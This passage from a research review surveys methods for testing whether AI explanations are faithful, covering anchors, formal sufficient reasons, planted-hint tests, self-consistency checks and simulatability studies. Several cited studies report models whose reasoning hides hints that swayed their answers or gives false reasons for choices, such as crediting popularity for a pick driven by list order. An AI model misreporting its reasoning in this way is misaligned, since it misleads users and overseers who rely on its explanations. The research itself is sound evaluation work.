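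Different kinds of explanation can also conflict. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to explain how they decided whether two records described the same thing. For some models, the highest-scoring features were often not the ones whose change would reverse the decision.

Small, accidental differences in training can also change how an explanation ranks words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. It also reports a preliminary test on text that ranked words by the attention they received in ten slightly altered copies of a language model. The order of "not" and "bad" flipped 40% of the time. Attention weights are not Shapley values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to this test.

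### Reasons that guarantee an output

A *formally sufficient reason*, unlike an anchor, is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, find one by translating the model into a logical formula. They start with every feature and try leaving out one at a time. A program called a solver then searches for an input that shares the remaining features but gets a different output. If none exists, they drop the feature permanently. In their example, a toy model classifies a bear as a mammal using seven features, and the procedure reduces these to one, that bears produce milk.

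No feature can be dropped from the final set, but a smaller set of different features may exist. The procedure calls the solver once per feature, and the time each call takes can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Finding the smallest set is believed to be even harder. For models made of a hundred or so small decision trees, turning an anchor into a sufficient reason took between 0.1 and 8 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Finding the smallest sufficient reason took up to 63 seconds.

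Ignatiev and colleagues also used the solver to check anchors. For a pit viper, the anchor was that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Across five tabular datasets, the share of anchors with at least one such counterexample was 3.0%, 80.5%, 84.4%, 99.4% and 99.7%.

This test is stricter than the method's guarantee, which allows an anchor to fail on 5% of copies. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by pointing out that the inventors introduced anchors as rules for which changes to the other features do not matter. But many counterexamples are inputs that cannot occur. When *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used known relations between features to rule out impossible inputs, over 60% of anchors were correct in most cases.

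Two studies measured precision instead of looking for a single counterexample. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that anchors were neither precise nor short, and *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found that their precision on images of digits was far below the requested 0.95. Both drew their test inputs differently from the anchor software, so the results mainly show that the guarantee does not hold for inputs drawn in other ways. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on incomes, rearrests and loans. In every case, it found anchors that could apply to the same input but had different outputs. The inventors of anchors had thought such conflicts unlikely.

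For text, a guarantee against every possible change is usually useless, because the only sufficient reason is the whole text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows each word outside the reason to change only within a region around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours in meaning. The researchers tested anchors on two datasets, with two small networks for each. The anchors' average precision was between 0.97 and 0.996, but only 0% to 12.5% held throughout the region. Some of these failures may never occur in real text, because the region contains points that match no actual word. The researchers also note that anchors were not designed for this guarantee.

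Their method can extend an anchor by the fewest words needed to make it hold. It can also prove that a decision depends on words that should not matter, such as a director's name, by showing that no sufficient reason exists without them. It helped explain why one network mislabelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The sufficient reason included "not", which the network had treated as a sign of a bad review. Such findings give developers grounds to change a model, but the networks in this study took inputs of at most 100 words.

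### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Since formal proofs are out of reach for large language models, researchers usually test explanations by changing the input and running the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness:

- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
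- The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ when the inputs and outputs are alike.
- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. It underlies *erasure* tests, which delete the words with the highest scores and expect the output to change.

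Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them. Two of them fail in simple cases. Claude adds 36 and 59 by different reasoning from carrying the 1, but gets the same total. "Not" and "bad" do not contribute independently, even in a small classifier.

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that all three assumptions fail for language models. The model assumption fails, they say, because one model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The prediction assumption fails because tiny changes to the prompt, such as a missing comma, can change an answer. Linearity fails, in their view, because a model may ignore the input and answer from memory. Models can still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for self-explanations.

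Testing is still possible when a model's answers vary randomly, but it takes more computation. Admoni and colleagues avoid the variation by measuring the probability of a fixed answer, as ContextCite does. Without access to probabilities, a researcher can compare how often an answer appears under each prompt. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60 runs of each prompt by ordinary statistical standards.

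A faithful explanation should include some of a model's sensitivity to wording. If removing a comma changes the answer, the comma mattered. But the output may change only because the deletion damaged the sentence, as can happen in an anchor search. Researchers can estimate this effect by deleting other passages of similar length.

The argument from memory is weaker than it looks. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation's faithfulness can be called into question if the answer stays the same after the words it credits are removed. But the model may have used those words when they were present and relied on memory when they were not. An unchanged answer shows that the words weren't necessary, not that the model didn't use them. A better test would change a fact in the text to contradict what the model remembers, then check which version the answer matches.

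However, a test needs none of the three assumptions if the explanation makes a definite prediction, such as a model's counterfactual about its own answer. For example, a model might state that it would have recommended another drug if the patient had been pregnant. A researcher can make that change, run the model many times and count how often the recommendation changes. This gives the graded result that Jacovi and Goldberg want, but correct predictions do not establish how the model reached its answer, as the addition example showed.

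## Automated tests of whether explanations are true

If an explanation makes a definite prediction about a model, anyone who can run the model can check it. Most explanations only give reasons, so researchers need another way to test whether those reasons are true. They can plant an influence in the prompt, which the explanation should then mention. They can also give the explanation to a second model and measure whether this helps it predict the first. These tests need no human participants, so researchers can run them thousands of times.

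### Planted hints

In a planted-hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention the hint.

Young (2026) reviews the early results in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such cues swayed models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

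Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the same kinds of hints. The five kinds that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. The rate also varied widely with the hint's content. It was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

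These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier result. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Two ways of judging within the study also gave different results. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. The reasoning probably often mentioned the professor and then argued for the same answer on other grounds.

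Users who read only the final answers are also less likely to learn about the hint than those who read the reasoning. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The newest of these tests resembles the work of agents, which often learn about a user from documents instead of from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted signs of the user's views and checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it would tailor its answer to them. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and the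 model either reads it in a plain summary or has to infer it from raw material such as emails.

All 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had an effect of at most 7 points. Some answers may have left out the decision because the cue didn't influence them. Between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on the condition, and with only two sides to choose from, some would have done so without the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue.

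Papers from late 2026, including *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report that models' written reasoning often omits factors that influenced the answer, although reasoning models omit less than other models.

A test that examines only the answers a hint changed has another weakness, because a model that always blamed the hint would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included an equal number of cases where the hint agreed with the answer the model gave without it. Some prompts asked whether a person had behaved badly in a dispute and included the user's opinion. When the researchers asked whether the verdict would change without that opinion, Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes, whether or not this was true, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no.

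The training on prompt edits described earlier helped, although its data did not target planted hints. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it had not. The larger model, which had recognised none of the cases where the opinion had mattered before training, now recognised only 11% of them.

### Self-consistency checks

A self-consistency check tests a claim in a model's self-explanation by running the model again and checking whether its behaviour matches the claim. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applies such checks to counterfactuals and to two kinds of explanation that pick out important words.

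In the researchers' example of a counterfactual, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The researchers ask for a small edit to the CV that would change this answer, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited CV in a new conversation, where the model cannot see which answer they want. The model accepts the candidate, so the explanation passes the test.

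For the other explanations, the model either lists the words it needs for its answer or blacks them out itself. The researchers then ask the original question about the blacked-out text and allow "unknown" as an answer. The explanation passes if the model answers "unknown", since it should not be able to answer without the words it needs.

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks, and no kind of explanation was reliable for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were most reliable for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 wrote good word lists for two other tasks but not for film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to its results. A user who has checked a model's explanations on one task therefore has little reason to trust them on another. These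 models date from 2023, but the newer tests of counterfactuals described earlier also found large differences between tasks.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model that blacked out an entire review would pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A model might also pass by answering "unknown" merely because the text has gaps. Passing doesn't require self-knowledge either. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model's explanations will match its behaviour if it imitates people well enough both when classifying a text and when explaining the result.

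The checks also don't work for most explanations in ordinary prose. If a model says it recommended a candidate for her "strong technical background", no single edit would prove that explanation right or wrong.

### A second model as observer

Even a loosely worded reason may help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much explanations help with such predictions, using other language models as observers. They expect planted-hint tests to become less useful as models stop being swayed by hints, and they quote a 2025 document in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful. But hints still swayed an average of between 20% and 45% of answers for each of Young's open-weight models.

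Suppose GPT-5.2 has judged from a short description that a patient has heart disease, and has explained why. An observer model reads the description and the answer, then the description of a second patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts GPT-5.2's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers run GPT-5.2 on the second patient to see which predictions were right. After many such pairs, they calculate the *normalized simulatability gain*:

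NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanations and A₁ the share with them. The result is 1 if the explanations remove every error, 0 if they make no difference, and negative if they make the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain was 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. Dividing by the remaining errors makes it possible to compare models that are easy to predict with models that are not.

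Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models with five observers on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except for the dilemmas, both cases in each pair came from real data tables or a published synthetic one, which avoids impossible combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Every model's explanations helped, and the gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 28%, so the largest models did not give the most useful explanations.

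Any sensible text about heart disease might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

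One pair of employees gives an example of the rest. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there less than two years, while Claude's emphasised her low pay for someone with a degree. The second employee had a higher degree and had stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly when given that model's explanation and wrongly when given the other's.

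Mayne, Kang and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a view the model has absorbed, such as that new employees tend to leave, can shape both its prediction and its explanation of the prediction, without the model examining how it reached its answer. The difference may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict the model, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model can report on its own computation.

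### When the stated principle does not hold

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so these figures may include some pairs that were simply hard to predict.

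One of these explanations concerned a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. A reader of the explanation would expect the same choice, since swerving still meant steering into pedestrians, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle against actively harming people, then violated it when the genders were swapped.

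In both versions, the models' choices killed the men and spared the women. This looks like a preference for saving women, which neither explanation mentioned. But the researchers recorded only one answer per model to each version, and a model with no preference between two options may choose at random. Running each version 30 times would show whether gender determined the choices. If it did, a developer would have found a value judgement that the model's explanation omitted, and a reason to change the model.

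Across the datasets, the misleading explanations did not mainly hide social bias. When the task was to predict income, observers were more likely to be misled if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if the difference was in race, sex or age. A model would have no obvious reason to conceal its use of education or occupation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the information most relevant to the task.

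### Unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts

In their August 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues found much less value in self-explanations. They used the surprising behaviours described earlier, such as the misread computer program. A language model had found these behaviours by reading 30 responses to each prompt, and then tested possible causes by editing the prompt.

Five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions based on these experiments, such as whether renaming two variables would remove the mistake. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The observers answered with and without the model's explanation of its own behaviour. Explanations from the untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve their answers.

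After training, the models wrote reports on the causes of their behaviour. These reports helped weak observers but misled strong ones. Strong observers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so believing a false report could reduce their accuracy more.

The training did help the larger model tell when a planted hint had caused its answer. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, while Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, reached 64%. The smaller model did not improve. Both models learned much more from practising yes-or-no questions about particular edits than from writing explanations.

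The same method can uncover false reasoning without a planted hint. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and attributed the choice to the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model almost always wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of 30 responses, the reasoning did not mention how the model would portray him.

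Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers three tools that translate a model's internal states into descriptions or lists of concepts. As with self-explanations, none improved the observers' predictions of these behaviours. The descriptions usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the causal link between them.

### Attribution scores put into words

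A prose explanation and a list of word scores are hard to compare directly. In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested both the same way by turning the scores into sentences. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. MExGen scored the sentences and words of each passage, and a fixed template presented the highest-scoring ones with wording such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The models also wrote their own explanations, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it.

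The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
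| Highest-scoring sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words, the most familiar form of attribution, were practically useless. Rewriting the evidence as smoother prose removed most of its value, even though the rewriter was told to add nothing. The score for a whole sentence was several times more useful than the model's own justification.

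The large gains from reasoning may come more from what it reveals about the passage than from what it reveals about the model. Two questions about one passage can overlap so much that an explanation of the first answer also reveals the second. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded. The observer had first guessed a date, but with the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Reasoning from one model also helped to predict the others. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2.

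The study also trained small models to imitate the three question-answering models, with and without explanations in the training material. Only the reasoning helped consistently. The attribution sentences had helped GPT-5 mini but did not reliably help the small models, so the ranking of explanations depends on how the observer uses them.

### Why the results disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient's record contains about a dozen facts, and an explanation that names the important ones covers most of what could change. A prompt taken from a real conversation can change in many more ways, and the cause of an odd response may be as trivial as the order of a list. The researchers also selected behaviour for being unexpected, so explanations of more ordinary responses might do better.

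The tabular study's own results support this view. Its average gain was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%. In a smaller test with written questions about social stereotypes, the gains were 9% for one model and 3% for another.

Explanations also help some observers more than others. In the tabular study, Qwen3-32B predicted 65% of answers correctly without explanations and 77% with them. Gemini 3 Flash, tested on a smaller sample, went from 79% to 84%. The normalized gains are 34% and 23%, so the stronger observer benefited less even after accounting for its higher starting accuracy. A test with only weak observers would overstate how much explanations help strong ones.

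Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Perhaps seeing two slightly different cases side by side made it more likely to predict different answers. Explanations that correct this error are useful, but they would help a person less if that person didn't have the same tendency.

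The choice of counterfactual may matter most. In the tabular study, explanations became less useful as the second case moved further from the first. In the August study, the edits that had no effect were ones the investigating model had picked as promising, so observers had to tell real causes from merely plausible ones. A plausible but false explanation does the most harm in that task. In the June study, the second question was drawn at random from the same passage, which favoured explanations that repeated the passage's facts.

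Longer explanations may help in some settings and hurt in others. Reasoning written before the answer was the best explanation in the June study, but for the Qwen 3 models in the tabular study, short explanations written for the user worked better. Those models' reasoning was more than five times as long as the short explanations, and observers may have had trouble finding the decisive factor in it.

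The studies differ in task, observer and counterfactual all at once, so their results cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from the other two by giving the same observers both kinds of task and choosing the edits in the same way. Until then, a gain measured on patient records is poor evidence that a chatbot's explanation of a strange answer will help anyone predict the next one.

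## Can people predict the model better with an explanation?

Most automated tests use a second model in place of a human reader. Experiments with human readers are slower and much rarer. They also have to account for what people already expect the model to do, because an explanation can improve someone's predictions only where their initial predictions were wrong or uncertain.

### What people expect before anyone explains

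Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. Their *human generalization function*, b(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is the belief of a person who has seen how model *f* answered question *x*′ that it will answer question *x* correctly.

Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, arithmetic and tracking players who swap positions in a football match.

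Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT to find pairs that would. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified the pair that had 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt. By BERT's estimates, people are more likely to revise their view of a model after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

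Generalizing in this way can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is never worse than the first, but a user who sees it handle the harder calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly and 100 incorrectly.

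To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. Each question earns

*y* · *b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much it matters to foresee a wrong answer. The total is then divided by its highest possible value. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure of it, and setting α to 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. For the first user, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, scored worst, with 0.466. For the second, the order reversed, with 0.392 for Alpaca and 0.379 for GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence where mistakes are costly.

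The reversal is very small. At the 99% setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. They gave Alpaca about a 61% chance. Each score also rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The safer conclusion is that people were overconfident in all eight models on the questions the models got wrong, and to about the same degree.

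In one pair of questions, Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. In another, it correctly answered a question about tracking football players but then failed an almost identically worded one. In both cases, participants who saw the correct first answer had raised their estimate of the chance that the model would get the second question right.

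Other research suggests why people mispredict models. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Models are also poor at predicting what users expect, and the strongest model in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) anticipated only about 40% of what users wanted from a response.

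Vafa and colleagues scored eight models, all available by early 2024. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, and people have had more time to learn where models fail. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with newer models, so the scores are out of date, but people probably still generalize from one answer to the next.

### Expected reasons and actual ones

People can also be wrong about why a model gives an answer. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compares the words people thought would matter to a model with the words that did, and calls the match *importance alignment*.

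Their models judged whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test cases came from a dataset whose contributors tried to write sentences that would fool a model. Contributors who succeeded explained why the correct label was right and why they thought the model got it wrong. For 60 of these cases, three of the researchers marked the words that the contributor seemed to consider important, then correlated these marks with each model's Integrated Gradients scores. Because some words might get high scores in any sentence, the researchers subtracted the correlation they obtained with an explanation of a different case.

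The smaller version of each model matched people's reasons better than the larger one.

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| ELECTRA | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.21 |

A much simpler model that ignored word order scored only 0.04, so small size alone did not produce a match. Among the other models, accuracy and importance alignment were practically unrelated. Developers therefore can't assume that making a model more accurate will bring its reasons closer to the ones people expect.

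All of this depends on Integrated Gradients, which did little better than guessing in most of the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, so a low score may come from the attribution method rather than the model. The study also covers only wrong answers, and the contributors' explanations mix reasons for the correct label with guesses about the model's mistake. Like the survey of beliefs, it concerns models that few people still use. Neither study tested whether an explanation would have corrected people's expectations.

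### What 26 students learned from anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented anchors, ran such a test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models that did three kinds of task: predicting incomes, predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answering questions about two pictures.

For the income and rearrest datasets, each student looked through ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and once more after seeing a second. A student who saw anchors for one dataset saw LIME scores for the other. For each picture, the students predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to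 choose "I don't know".

On the income data, a single anchor raised the students' precision, the share of their predictions that were right, from 54.8% to 100%. But their coverage, the share of cases in which they made a prediction at all, fell from 79.6% to 43.1%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that they predicted correctly:

- before the anchor: 0.548 × 0.796 = 0.436
- after the anchor: 1.000 × 0.431 = 0.431

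The students got about 43% of all cases right either way, but their confident errors fell from 36% of all cases to none. The table below shows the same calculation for the other conditions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of all cases that the students predicted correctly, and the second is the percentage they got wrong. They answered "I don't know" in the remaining cases.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
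|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 44 / 36 | 61 / 28 | 43 / 0 | 71 / 8 | 54 / 8 |
| Rearrest | 53 / 11 | 54 / 1 | 24 / 1 | 46 / 17 | 43 / 2 |
| First picture | 24 / 15 | 41 / 30 | 30 / 2 | – | – |
| Second picture | 21 / 10 | 41 / 13 | 27 / 0 | – | – |

Students with anchors made very few errors, but students with LIME made more correct predictions in every comparison. Which explanation is better depends on how much harm an error does. After one explanation on the income data, LIME led to 18 more correct predictions per 100 cases than an anchor did, but also 28 more wrong ones. LIME was better there only if a wrong prediction does less than about two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. Knowing when not to guess is very useful to a doctor who can refer doubtful cases to a colleague. After two explanations on the same data, the error rates were equal and LIME led to 16 more correct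 predictions per 100 cases.

These numbers are also noisy. On the rearrest data, a second LIME explanation apparently raised the errors from 1% to 17%. If half of the students saw each type of explanation, each result for incomes and rearrests is based on about 130 answers, and the perfect precision after one anchor is based on about 56 predictions. Practice may also account for some of the change, because every student predicted without explanations first, and no group saw more of the model's outputs without explanations.

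Anchors were quicker to use. On the income data, students took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 thought their predictions were more precise with anchors. The other two didn't think so, but they also did better with anchors.

None of the three tasks involved a language model in today's sense. Two used tables of facts about people. In the third, a system answered short questions about a picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues limited it to the five most common answers.

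### When people have to answer every case

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to correct the weaknesses of such experiments. They made participants predict the model's output in every case, because an "I don't know" option favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They also chose equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, so that participants could not do well by working out the correct label and assuming the model's output would match it.

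Thirty-two undergraduates took part and gave 2,166 answers. They predicted two small neural networks, one that labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people's incomes. There were two types of test:

- In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs a second time.
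- In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then did so again with an explanation of the original output.

Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods. The *decision boundary* method shows a series of edits to the input that ends with a different output. The *prototype* method shows a similar example that the model has learned to use for comparison. The *composite* method combines the other four. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on income data. The table shows the change in percentage points after explanations, with the same answers grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

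| Method | Text | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on incomes (*p* = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. The prototype method also requires a model built for the purpose, so its success is weak evidence about explaining existing models. The best evidence that a post-hoc explanation helped people predict a model is therefore the result for LIME on tabular data.

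No method clearly helped on text, but the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit. The margin of error for LIME was 9.6 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Participants also saw the same questions twice, and no control group saw them twice without explanations. Practice could therefore have inflated the gains, although the small changes on text suggest it did not add much.

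The results for anchors are much weaker here than in the 2018 experiment, as one would expect if anchors mainly show people when to abstain, since these participants could not abstain. In one test item, the model had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and could not help people predict the new label, which was negative. LIME did not help either, because it gave very small weights to all five of its words, including the three that the edit had changed. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

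LIME did better with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had also labelled positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights. The edit kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could infer that the label would probably stay positive. Of the six participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, three predicted the label correctly before seeing them and five did afterwards. Both edited sentences read oddly, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, and people may predict a model better on more natural sentences.

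Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would get the next answer right. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The students who preferred anchors in 2018 may have been right about their own precision, but researchers generally can't find out whether explanations help by asking readers.

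### Predicting GPT-4 from its own explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) repeated the counterfactual test with a large language model, GPT-4. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

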